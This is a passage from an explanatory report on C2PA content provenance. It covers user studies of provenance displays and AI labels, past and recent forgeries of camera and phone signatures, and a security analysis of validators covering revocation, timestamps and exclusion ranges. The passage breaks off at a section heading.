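Feng and colleagues tested displays based on C2PA's design with 595 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated posts in a mock Twitter feed, then rated them again with provenance information added. They rated how much they trusted the image or video and how much they agreed with the claim attached to it, both on five-point scales. For about half of the participants, the display marked some records as incomplete or invalid.

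Provenance information helped most when it showed that someone had combined several images to deceive people. Agreement with the false claims attached to these composites fell by 0.92 points for a lifestyle post and 0.82 points for a post about national affairs. The condition of the provenance record itself had a less welcome effect. The following table shows the average change in agreement after participants saw the provenance display.

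| Record shown | Claim was true | Claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a feed with mixed records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

An invalid record lowered people's belief in true claims by more than a point. Only two posts carried the invalid mark, so some of the effect could come from the posts themselves. But the researchers also compared the same posts with and without the mark. With it, agreement was 1.16 points lower for a news article and 0.54 points lower for a video, although both were genuine.

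The normal record slightly raised agreement with true claims and did not raise agreement with false ones. This is only weak evidence that a normal record doesn't make false captions more believable, because the false posts with normal records included a composite image whose provenance display revealed the editing.

Participants rated their own understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5, but their comments suggested that some had misunderstood it. One asked for green to mark trustworthy posts and red for untrustworthy ones, and another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with that of the content. Three of the five authors worked for Adobe or the BBC, both founders of C2PA, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

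AI labels cause similar confusion. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people, about half in the US and half in the EU, to judge whether the claims in social media posts were true. The posts paired both true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw the text "AI-Generated" on the AI images, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

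The researchers wanted to know whether labels make people think harder about a claim or whether people treat the label as a verdict on it. The results fit the second explanation, and people relied on the labels even when the labels were wrong. Participants rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they were not. But those who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made images.

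To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a score from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims that a participant rated as true, FA is the share of false claims rated as true, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true from false scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images. The pattern across the kinds of post is stronger evidence than the overall score, and it is worrying because an AI label cannot flag a false claim attached to a human-made image.

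Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether AI labels lower the credibility of text. One possible reason is the use of volunteer samples, so *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a probability sample of British adults. Half of them saw an article labeled as AI-generated, and the label lowered their rating of its accuracy.

More detailed disclosures may help people separate the two questions. LeeYouk and Karahalios showed 15 viewers nine posts about the US-Iran conflict, with varying information about how creators had used AI. Viewers consulted the disclosures, but thinking well of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust the content. That is arguably the right response, though 15 people are too few to show that it is typical.

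### The charge of overselling

The promises made for these schemes matter if people mistake a statement about origin for a verdict on the content. Alicia Revitsky Locker, Chad Heitzenrater and Todd Helmus criticise those promises in a June 2025 commentary for RAND, a US research organisation, titled *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. Nemecek and colleagues cite it for the argument that C2PA is not enough on its own to defend against misinformation, because it depends on voluntary adoption.

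In its September 2025 answers to common questions, C2PA describes its standard as "not a cure-all for misinformation" and as a complement to media literacy, fact-checking and forensic analysis. It also says that credentials make no judgement about whether provenance data is true. Yet in the same document it claims that a file with gaps in its history "can still be trusted based on the signer of the active Content Credential". A valid signature supports only the narrower claim that this signer stands behind this version of the file. BBC News was even less careful when it announced that its new feature "confirms where an image or video has come from". The page with that announcement now carries the correction about Haiti.

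The charge of overselling therefore applies more to C2PA's promoters than to its formal disclaimers. Young and colleagues, writing for another founding company, report general confusion about the purpose and limits of these methods and call for public education. Feng and colleagues also recommend education, along with clearer displays. A new name or icon is unlikely to be enough. Feng's team tested three designs and four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant difference in how well people thought they understood the display or in how much it moved their judgements towards the truth.

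## How do cameras and phones sign pictures, and how have the signatures been forged?

Canon and Nikon built cameras that signed their own photographs years before C2PA existed. Canon's system, Original Data Security, attached verification data to every picture a supported camera took, and a Canon kit checked whether anyone had since changed the pixels, time or GPS position. Kirk (2010) reported for the IDG News Service that the Associated Press used the system, and SecurityWeek pointed out that courts and insurers might rely on it too.

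In November 2010, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, which sells computer forensics tools, announced that it had extracted the signing keys from Canon cameras. Its press release, *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), said the company had used the keys to sign altered pictures, and that Canon's own kit accepted them as originals. ElcomSoft called the whole system useless. A forensics company has a commercial interest in saying so, but ElcomSoft also published the forged pictures, so anyone with Canon's kit could repeat the check. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw affected every Canon camera with the feature made until then. Kirk reported that ElcomSoft believed Canon could not fix the flaw because it lay in the design.

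Five months later, ElcomSoft (2011) announced the same result for Nikon's Image Authentication System, which Nikon had promoted to law enforcement, government agencies, insurers and news agencies. Nine models were vulnerable, from the D200 to the D3X. ElcomSoft contacted Nikon's offices in the US, Europe and Japan and received no meaningful response. Canon had not yet dealt with its own flaw either.

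In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2011) recalled a paper he had co-authored some fifteen years earlier, which proposed a hash chain to limit the damage from a stolen key. Each record in a hash chain includes a hash of the one before it. Someone who steals the key later can sign new forgeries, but can't insert a picture into an old sequence without changing every record after it.

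A private key is harder to protect in a camera than in a bank's guarded building, because the camera maker hands the key to the customer inside the product, and the customer may be the forger. Once someone has extracted a key, a signature made with it no longer shows that a camera took the picture, even if the camera signed the picture before the key was extracted.

### What happens before the signature

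Newer designs store the key in a protected component that can use it but is built never to release it. Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford, tested this approach with Canon and Reuters. According to the lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, the firmware hashes the pixels and Exif metadata, signs the hash with a private key unique to that camera, and adds the signature to the JPEG.

A picture has already come a long way by then. In a typical camera, the sequence is roughly this:

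1. The lens focuses light on the sensor, which measures its brightness at millions of points.
2. The image processor turns the measurements into a colour picture, reducing noise and adjusting the contrast.
3. The processor compresses the picture into a JPEG, and the firmware adds the time, the exposure and perhaps the location.
4. The firmware hashes the result and has the protected component sign it.

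The device normally signs the picture as its last step because a hard binding has to match the exact bytes of the finished file. A hash of the sensor's raw measurements would not match the JPEG that the photographer sends to a newspaper.

Anyone who relies on the signature therefore has to trust everything in the first three steps. The signing component receives only a hash, which doesn't show where the pixels came from. If faulty or altered firmware submits a picture that the sensor never captured, the signature will be just as valid. It will also be valid if the time is wrong because somebody set the clock incorrectly, or if the location is wrong because the GPS receiver is faulty. The signed record in Starling Lab's prototype begins only at the fourth step, so the lab overstates the case when it compares the record to a birth certificate that traces back to the sensor. Apple's design of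 September 2026 is an attempt to start at the first step by having the sensor contribute its own signatures.

A forger can therefore either extract the key or get a genuine device to sign a false picture. Protected hardware guards well against key extraction, which defeated Canon's and Nikon's signatures in 2010 and 2011. It does much less to stop a genuine device from signing a false picture, which is how the forgeries of 2025 and 2026 were made.

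The prototype also recorded each change made in the newsroom, such as a new caption or an adjustment in Photoshop, in a C2PA manifest and logged it on Hedera, a public ledger. Such a log makes it harder to rewrite a picture's editing history later, but it adds no evidence about what happened inside the camera.

### Four camera makers

In October 2023, Leica became the first established camera maker to sell a camera that signs pictures under the C2PA standard, the M11-P. The camera has a dedicated chip for signing on its main board, whereas most other makers add signing through firmware, according to The Phoblographer. Every M11-P buyer therefore has signing from the start. Firmware lets a maker add signing to cameras it has already sold, as Sony did in 2024 with the α1, a 2021 model.

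| Maker | First to sign under C2PA | Models so far | Basis for trusting the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P, October 2023 | 6 | C2PA's interim list, frozen at the end of 2025 |
| Sony | α1 and α7S III, March 2024 | 11 | Sony's own list |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, July 2025 | 2 | Canon's own list |
| Nikon | Z6III, August 2025 | 1, now suspended | None, since Nikon revoked the certificates |

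Sony goes furthest in checking its own pictures. Establishing that a Sony camera took a photograph requires both a valid C2PA signature from a Sony certificate and a second, proprietary signature that only Sony's own service can validate. With Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera also records depth information while taking the picture, which helps to distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. This helps to detect, for example, a mechanic photographing a monitor that shows somebody else's brake pad.

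Sony opened its checking service, Camera Verify, to individual photographers in December 2026, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. A photographer uploads a picture and receives a report with its own web address to send to a client or post online. The licence that makes the camera sign pictures costs $24.99 a year. After an initial allowance, the service provides one free report a month, or thirty for $7.99. It handles only still pictures. The photographer chooses most of what the report discloses. Sony warns that the report covers how a photo was created, not whether it shows what someone claims.

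The depth test provides evidence that a signature alone does not, but it is still a form of self-attestation, though a more thorough one. Sony makes the camera, issues the certificate, runs the test and writes the report, so an outsider who doubts the result cannot get a second opinion.

Canon joined C2PA in 2023, thirteen years after its first signing system was broken, reasoning that knowing where an image comes from is becoming as important as the image itself. Its two signing models are expensive professional bodies, and adoption among cameras in general is concentrated at the high end, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*. Most people who witness something newsworthy, however, will photograph it with a phone.

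As of 2026, no dedicated camera had passed C2PA's Conformance Program, and as of the middle of that year Leica, Canon and Nikon were not taking part in it. Sony was co-chairing C2PA at the end of the year, but its cameras still depended on Sony's own trust list. A validator that accepts only the official C2PA list would therefore not mark a correctly signed photograph from any of these makers as trusted. A picture editor who adds the makers' lists, or uses their checking services, relies on each manufacturer to vouch for its own cameras.

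### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon launched its Authenticity Service on 27 August 2025 as part of firmware version 2.00 for the Z6III, the first Nikon product to support the service. Nikon aimed it mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work has to be highly trustworthy. Photographers requested a certificate through Nikon's Imaging Cloud website and loaded it onto the camera.

Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken. His first example was a picture taken with a second camera that had no certificate, yet it passed validation as a Z6III picture. Nikon confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and suspended the service.

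By 22 September, Horshack had gone further and got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture as genuine. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows the picture, a pug in a pilot's uniform at the controls of an airliner. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen, so the camera's record of having captured it was false.

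The suspension had stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Imaging Cloud. So in the third week of September, Nikon emailed its registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told them that credentials on pictures they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to deal with the flaw quickly. But validation tools that did not check for revocation by default kept accepting his forgeries.

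Nikon responded much better than in 2011, when it barely reacted to the loss of its keys. However, revocation can't separate the flying pug from a news photograph taken with the same camera that afternoon, so the photographers who had adopted the service first, presumably because they needed it most, lost the credentials on honest work. The service was still offline a year later, in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

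The pug picture was signed because of a flaw in the firmware that decides which pictures reach the signing step. Horshack's camera was genuine, its certificate was valid, and the signature was mathematically sound. Nobody had to steal the key, so protecting it better would not have prevented this.

### The Pixel 10

In the same month, Google announced that its Pixel 10 phones would attach a Content Credential to every JPEG photo from the built-in camera app. The app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest grade in the Conformance Program. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain the design on Google's behalf in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*.

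The phone generates its signing keys inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip, and keeps them there. An outside evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, found the chip highly resistant to attempts to extract its keys or tamper with them. This is useful evidence about the chip, but it doesn't show whether the data that reaches the chip came from the phone's camera.

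Google's certificate authority then has to decide whether to certify a new key. It relies on key attestation, in which the phone's hardware produces a signed description of the device and of the key. From this the authority can check that:

- the request comes from a genuine physical phone,
- the phone started up securely with an approved version of Android,
- its system software has recent security updates,
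- the app asking for the certificate is the registered camera app, and
- the private key originated inside the security chip.

The authority issues a certificate only after that. To protect privacy, each key signs only one picture, so nobody can link two photographs by their keys.

The phone also produces its own trusted timestamps, so it can date a picture taken without a signal. A protected part of the processor keeps a clock that is separate from the one the user can set. This clock synchronises whenever the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. However, the timestamps are less independent than those from a separate server, because the date and the record of capture both come from the same phone and manufacturer.

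Lynch and Hanna give Google's reason for signing ordinary photographs instead of labelling only AI images. They cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels only on synthetic pictures wrongly assume that everything without a label is real. They would rather divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. An unlabelled picture would then simply be one of unknown origin. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a forged camera record does more damage once people have learned to look for proof of capture.

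Other phone apps have since passed the Conformance Program, including the camera app from the Chinese manufacturer Vivo and ProofMode Capture, a free app from the Guardian Project. So phones have overtaken dedicated cameras by C2PA's measure. One likely reason is that phone makers had already built secure chips and key attestation to protect payments and passwords, while camera makers had little need for them.

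But a phone is also a general-purpose computer, with a large operating system between the lens and the security chip. Lynch and Hanna concede that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current security updates. In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan demonstrated that an attacker who has taken over an Android phone's operating system can make the phone put valid signatures on false images, even though the keys never leave the chip. Google acknowledged the weakness but marked the report "Won't fix (infeasible)", on the grounds that a real remedy would require an impractical redesign of the system's software.

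The reply is probably honest. Security updates can fix the particular vulnerabilities that let an attacker in, and attestation can keep outdated or detectably altered phones from getting certificates. But as long as the operating system handles the picture before the chip signs it, the next vulnerability of that kind will have the same effect. Assurance Level 2 is therefore weaker evidence that a picture is genuine than that the signing key is secure.

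### Who would go to the trouble?

Defenders of signing phones reply that hardly anyone will break into an operating system to make a fake photo look real. Many people who post AI images don't even crop out a visible watermark. A scheme that stops nearly all casual fakes is worth having, even if a determined forger can defeat it. This argument is quite convincing for the garage's customer, since no mechanic will hack a phone to sell one set of brake pads.

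The trouble is that effort rises with the reward. The value of a signature as evidence can be written as a ratio:

odds after = odds before × Pr(signed | genuine) / Pr(signed | fake)

The odds here refer to whether the picture is genuine, before and after someone sees the valid signature. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer requires customers to use signing phones, so every genuine picture arrives signed. If only one faker in a thousand manages to get a signature, the ratio is 1,000. A claims adjuster who thought a photograph of a dented bumper was equally likely to be real or fake should, after seeing a valid signature, put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that it is real.

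Suppose the photograph supports an insurance claim for a burnt-out warehouse, and half of the people prepared to fake it would also find a way to get it signed. The ratio falls to 2, so even odds that the picture is genuine become only 2 to 1, although the phone, chip and signature are the same as before. The defenders' reply therefore holds for the average picture but not for one that could swing an election or start a war.

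Not every forger needs the skill to compromise a device. Someone who has one compromised device could sign pictures for others, which would lower the price of a forgery. The more reliable signatures are in everyday use, the more readily people will believe the rare forged one.

Nobody knows how often signatures are forged. The people behind the Canon, Nikon and Android forgeries described here all wanted to expose a weakness, and they published their results. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful forgery passes the check, so it gives nobody a reason to complain. In 2010 Vladimir Katalov, the chief executive of ElcomSoft, asked how anyone could be sure that others had not been forging Canon's signatures for years.

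Forging a signature is harder when attackers can't get hold of the machine that signs. The media that Young and colleagues trust most are an example, because Microsoft generates and signs them on its own servers. A camera can't be kept out of reach in this way, because whoever is taking the picture has to hold it at the event. When a lot depends on a signed photograph, an editor still has to ask for the neighbouring frames, telephone the photographer and look for other witnesses.

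## Do validators catch what they are meant to catch?

An editor who receives a signed photograph relies on the validator as well as the camera. If a forgery is exposed, the camera's maker can revoke the certificate behind it, but validators will keep accepting the forgery unless they check for the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues examined C2PA's rules and the validators that apply them in a security analysis published in April 2026 and revised in June. They call it the first comprehensive, independent analysis of its kind. By their account, C2PA fails all five security goals they considered, including the two it sets for itself.

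Nine of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and Edward Zieglar works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The eleventh, Neal Krawetz, founded the forensics company Hacker Factor and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC. He also develops software for analysing pictures, an alternative to signed provenance, so he has some stake in the outcome. The NSA is a less likely critic, because it and allied agencies published guidance in favour of Content Credentials in January 2025.

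### How a formal-methods analysis works

The full study covers version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program. A shorter summary extends the criticism of the specification to versions 2.3 and 2.4. The researchers read the rules, ran files through public validators, and analyzed the core protocols with formal methods.

Formal methods use mathematics to establish what a system can and can't do, instead of testing it on examples. To analyse a protocol, researchers describe each party's role as a series of messages and list the keys that party holds. They then add an imaginary attacker who can read, block, replace and recombine the messages but can't break the cryptography. A program searches for every essentially different way the protocol could run. The UMBC team used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which starts from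 what one honest party has seen and works out what else could have happened.

In the brake-pad example, the honest party could be the customer's validator, which has just accepted a photograph with signature s and timestamp t. The researchers want to know whether the following always holds:

validator accepts (s, t) ⇒ the signing tool produced s and obtained t for it

If the program finds no sequence of events that breaks the rule, the protocol has this property, at least as modeled. One counterexample would disprove this.

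According to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, earlier studies had identified possible problems with C2PA, but none had modelled the specification in this way. The method can reveal a structural weakness that tests on ordinary files would miss, because ordinary files don't show an attacker interfering between two steps. It can't reveal a programming error in a particular validator or show how often anyone exploits a weakness. The finding about timestamps came from the formal model, while the other findings come mainly from the wording of the rules and from tests of real products.

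| Goal | Set by | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators detect tampering with the Content Credential |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range |
| Timestamp agreement | Golaszewski and colleagues | The signing tool and the validator agree on the timestamp |
| Validator consistency | Golaszewski and colleagues | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree about any claim |
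| Strong file integrity | Golaszewski and colleagues | Validators detect a change anywhere in the file, including ordinary metadata |

C2PA could fairly object to being marked down on goals it never adopted, especially strong file integrity, since it deliberately lets people edit some metadata after signing. Its failure on its own two goals is harder to dismiss, but both failures come from the same fault. If validators still accept a stolen key after the issuer has revoked its certificate, the thief can sign anything, and every guarantee that depends on the signature fails. That fault alone would be enough to produce the result "fails all five goals".

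### Revoked certificates that still pass

Validators don't have to check for revocation, which is a flaw. C2PA made the online check optional to protect the privacy of the person examining the file.

Another common way to check is for the issuer to publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked, which the validator downloads and searches on the user's own device. The issuer then never learns which certificate the user was checking. Golaszewski and colleagues note that C2PA expressly forbids such lists, although they protect privacy much better than individual queries do. Privacy alone therefore can't justify the ban. But the lists can grow long, and this could matter for phones like the Pixel 10, which uses a new key for every picture.

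The researchers illustrate the problem with an AI-generated picture that Adam Horshack got his Nikon Z6III to sign. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect website still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, correctly reported it as invalid. Both had passed the Conformance Program, but neither showed users that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

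This also weakens C2PA's ability to enforce its rules, since cancelling a certificate is a standard response to a signer that misbehaves. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, by the security company NCC Group, considers the analysis alongside a report on surveillance risks by the human-rights organisation WITNESS, and argues that the scheme's governance remedies fail at the technical level.

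Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require strict, privacy-preserving revocation checks. Even a strict check needs some judgement about older files. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a key may have been revoked because of a later compromise, which would not invalidate everything its owner signed before then. If a thief stole a newspaper's key in June, photographs the paper signed in May could still be good evidence. Nikon's case was worse because the flaw had been in the firmware from the start, so there was no safe period. In either case, the validator has to establish when the tool signed the picture.

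### Timestamps that someone can replace

A trusted timestamp is meant to show when the tool signed a record, but nothing in the signed record refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues used a formal model and found that the tool and the validator can therefore end up with different timestamps for the same signature.

They confirmed this with a real image. After they altered its timestamp, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original. They also report that conforming validators (those approved by the Conformance Program) may accept conflicting timestamps as valid.

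The gap arises because the server can attest only to an existing signature, so the camera app can't include the server's response in the record it has just signed. C2PA also lets a phone sign offline and get a timestamp later, and it uses timestamps mainly to check certificates, a narrower job than dating a photograph.

The harm from replacing a timestamp depends on how people read it. A timestamp gives only the latest date a picture could have been made, so a later timestamp from an honest server is still true but less informative. It becomes misleading when a validator displays it as the date of the picture. The credential might then support a false caption that presents an old photograph of a flood as yesterday's.

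The researchers propose putting evidence of the time into an assertion, which the tool's own signature would cover. They say this design is not vulnerable to the same manipulation. A validator could also describe the existing timestamp more carefully, for example as "signed no later than" a given date, although this wouldn't restore a date that someone had replaced.

### Locations and lottery numbers

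A photograph's location can also be unreliable if the file's hash does not cover it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves GPS data out of the hash by putting it in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from this phone and opened the file in ProofMode Verify, another conforming validator. ProofMode Verify displayed the false location and did not detect the change.

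Leaving the location out of the signature is reasonable because it lets a photographer who wants to hide where a source lives delete the coordinates without invalidating the signature on the whole picture. By C2PA's terms, the test did not tamper with the content, because C2PA distinguishes the pixels, which it calls digital content, from metadata such as a location. Nobody had vouched for the excluded coordinates, but a person who sees a map next to a valid signature cannot know that. The validator's display was therefore at least as much to blame as the signing rule.

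The researchers suggest using additional signatures to handle such deletions. If the phone signed the location separately, for example, the photographer could remove it, but nobody could substitute a different one unnoticed. This would serve the same privacy purpose with a smaller loss of protection, but it would make the record more complicated.

On 2 October 2026, Buchanan (2026) published a more serious demonstration in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*. It was a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August and a trusted timestamp from several hours before the draw. He had edited the numbers in afterwards, crudely enough for anyone to notice, but none of the validators he could find flagged anything unusual. The timestamp server had worked correctly. The weakness was in the exclusion ranges, which a dishonest signer can misuse. He credits Krawetz with warning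 about large exclusion ranges in June 2025.

Buchanan is only partly right to blame the specification. A validator that followed version 2.3's rules on checking and reporting exclusions should at least have flagged the lottery ticket. But C2PA itself warns that exclusion ranges combined with padding may let an attacker change what people see in a file without invalidating the hash, and this warning leaves the problem to whoever writes the validator.

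Buchanan decided against recommending that C2PA abolish exclusion ranges because he concluded that some file formats need them. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that the software must correct after inserting the manifest. He instead recommends that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each format a tool may exclude and require validators to enforce those limits. Golaszewski and colleagues call for protecting the entire file, including ordinary metadata. Buchanan's proposal fits better with the way files work, but it would stop people from altering locations only if C2PA also removed GPS data from the permitted exclusions.

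Version 2.3, by contrast, added exclusion ranges to the method that hashes a file segment by segment, to make hashing more flexible.

### One file, two verdicts

Validators disagreed on other files besides the Nikon picture. Golaszewski and colleagues tested several widely used validators and found that one could mark an image valid while another marked it invalid. Users could also get conflicting answers about whether AI had made a picture.

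Validators that use different trust lists will inevitably disagree sometimes, and the researchers' consistency goal allows for that. The researchers attribute the contradictions they found to missing information in the files, overly permissive rules, and a certification process that doesn't check the source code.

Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a validator only has to support at least one version of the specification. When it meets a feature from a version it doesn't support, it may ignore that feature and process the rest of the manifest. C2PA chose this approach so that older software could still read newer files. That is sensible for a document format, where a missing decorative feature does little harm, but in a security check the ignored feature could be the one that would have changed the result.

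Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that C2PA require consistency across validators. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification helps a little by letting the signing tool state in the claim which version it followed. But the statement is optional, and it doesn't ensure that two validators will treat the file the same way.

More informative results would also make disagreements easier to resolve. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, each result should include a timestamp, the version of the method used and the status of the credential, because otherwise people can keep relying on a conclusion after the conditions that justified it have changed. Validators should also distinguish between files that never had a credential, files that lost one and files whose credential is no longer valid, and they should report a contradiction between a manifest and a watermark as a separate result.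 An editor who got "valid" from one website and "invalid" from another could then at least find out whether the second had checked something the first had skipped.

Developers also make mistakes that no specification can prevent. Drupal, a widely used program for running websites, has an experimental module for checking Content Credentials. An update in autumn 2026 fixed several faults that could have led to an incorrect trust verdict (TheDropTimes, *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps*, 2026).

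### Credentials that expire

Arizona's Secretary of State ran a pilot that attached Content Credentials to official images. One image passed validation in January 2025. A year later it failed on both the Verify and Inspect websites, although nobody had changed the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues say some signed media have become unverifiable within months, partly because of expired certificates. They compare this with US legal requirements to keep election records for 22 months, political advertising records for two years and some financial records for 25 months. An election office that relied on credentials like Arizona's could become unable to verify a record it was still legally required to keep.

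This is hard to reconcile with C2PA's promises. C2PA gives the example of a camera that signs a photograph, and says the manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". In a presentation for the International Press Telecommunications Council, Quinn (2025) gave a similar assurance about certificates on C2PA's interim list. If a tool signed content while its certificate was valid, the content would "always be considered valid against the legacy trust model".

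Both promises are conditional. Certificates expire so that a lost or stolen key doesn't remain useful forever. A photograph's signature remains valid after its certificate expires only if it has a trusted timestamp, which C2PA does not strictly require. Quinn's assurance also requires the validator to keep using the old trust model. No one can tell from the photograph whether these conditions will still hold when it is needed as evidence.

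None of the researchers' six recommendations to policymakers concerns expiry directly. Requiring a timestamp would be the obvious remedy, but a phone without a connection couldn't always get one at the moment of capture. A public office that signs documents at a desk doesn't have that problem, so a stricter rule for archives seems reasonable even if C2PA keeps the flexible one for cameras.

### Certification without inspection

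The Conformance Program should have caught at least some of these faults before C2PA approved the products. The Content Authenticity Initiative, the industry group behind the Verify website, says in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the programme ensures products "behave consistently and predictably". It contrasts this "verifiable behavior" with mere claims of utility.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on companies' own reports of compliance, and that nobody examined how a product worked or read its source code. The programme also defined no security requirements for validators. Its assurance levels cover how signing keys are protected, so they don't show whether a validator checks for revoked certificates.

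C2PA's reliance on paperwork adds another layer of self-attestation. A camera maker vouches for its photographs, and a validator's developer vouches for the program that checks them. C2PA collects both sets of statements, but collecting them doesn't independently verify how either product behaves. This approach probably made it easier to approve many products quickly, and the researchers studied an early version of the programme.

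The researchers recommend independent security audits of certified products. Audits would probably catch validators that ignore the existing rules on exclusion ranges. Audits alone would not deal with revocation, because a validator can skip the revocation check and still comply with the specification, so C2PA has to change the specification as well.

### What C2PA has changed

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3, released in December 2025, incorporate some of their suggestions, but their summary doesn't list which ones. The clearest match in version 2.3 is the option to declare a specification version, since they had identified the missing version number as a cause of contradictory results. The researchers could still change the location in one of the Pixel 10 Pro's photographs.

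The researchers say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. The quantum-resistant signatures in version 2.5 don't address these faults either, because none of the attacks required breaking the existing cryptography, which the researchers call "battle tested". C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the analysis.

The criticism is strongest where C2PA could act now and has no clear reason to wait, as with lists of revoked certificates or limits on exclusion ranges. It is weaker as an argument against provenance in general. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea and hope later versions will adopt the rest of their recommendations.

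### Flaws in the shared library

Instead of writing their own code to implement the specification, many products use an open-source code library that Adobe maintains under the Content Authenticity Initiative. The library's core is written in the programming language Rust, and versions for websites, Android, Apple devices and other systems are built around that core.

In one six-month period of 2026, Adobe disclosed more than 100 vulnerabilities in this software, according to the US National Vulnerability Database. Some allowed files to bypass signature verification. Others could let an attacker read or write files on the computer running the software, or crash it.

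Two entries republished by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, illustrate the less dramatic flaws. INCIBE gives each entry a severity score from 0 to 10. Its *CVE-2026-34688* (2026), from 12 May, concerns a flaw in how the library handled input, which an attacker could use to crash an application. It scored 6.2, or medium. Version 0.80.1 of the Rust library fixed that flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34712* (2026), published on 9 June, lists the same version as vulnerable to another crash, with a high score of 7.5, so developers who had installed the May fix had to update again.

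sec-certs' *CVE-2026-48296* (2026) records another medium-severity flaw on 14 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48439* (2026) and *CVE-2026-48444* (2026) record two more flaws on 11 August. The first let an attacker exhaust a system's resources and scored 7.5. The second was an arithmetic error that could also crash an application and scored 6.2. Version 0.90.6 of the Rust library fixed both August flaws.

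A crash leaves the user without a result, but it doesn't make a forged photograph pass. This matters most for a service that checks uploads automatically and must decide how to handle a file it couldn't process. The flaws in signature verification are more serious because they affect the result itself. The total of more than 100 is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how hard people looked, and publishing flaws makes a company easier to trust than hiding them would.

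When validators share a library, one correction can fix many products, but only after each developer installs it. Two validators that run the same code will also probably make the same mistake, so an editor who wants to confirm a result should use a second validator built on different software.

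## Does signing inside the image sensor close the gap?

Nikon's Z6III signed the picture of the pug in the airliner even though its sensor never captured it. Even a flawless validator would have accepted the picture until Nikon revoked the certificate. The camera could sign it because ordinary software handles the pixels between the sensor and the signature. Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode announced on 9 September 2026, is meant to remove that gap. At the launch, Apple (2026) said the new main camera sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro "can sign every pixel it sees".

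Signing that early is awkward because a sensor doesn't produce a viewable picture. Each point on it measures only one colour, and software has to estimate the others from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. Apple (2026) explains in its technical description that other makers therefore sign at the end of processing. Apple's phone instead makes a signed "digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a viewable reference image.

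### From the sensor to the negative

Each sensor generates its own key pair when the factory first starts it up and never releases the private key, according to *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026). Apple certifies only the public key. The factory also links the sensor's key to that of the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's separate security processor, so Apple can later check that both keys came from the same phone.

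Suppose the mechanic photographs the brake pad in Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a restricted state where its own firmware can't modify the pixel data. It signs the raw data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. An attacker who controls the operating system could still delete the data, but any change would invalidate the signature.

The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom. The phone then stores everything in DNG, a common format for raw photographs, next to the ordinary picture. The mechanic can edit the ordinary picture as usual.

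### Two bounds on the time

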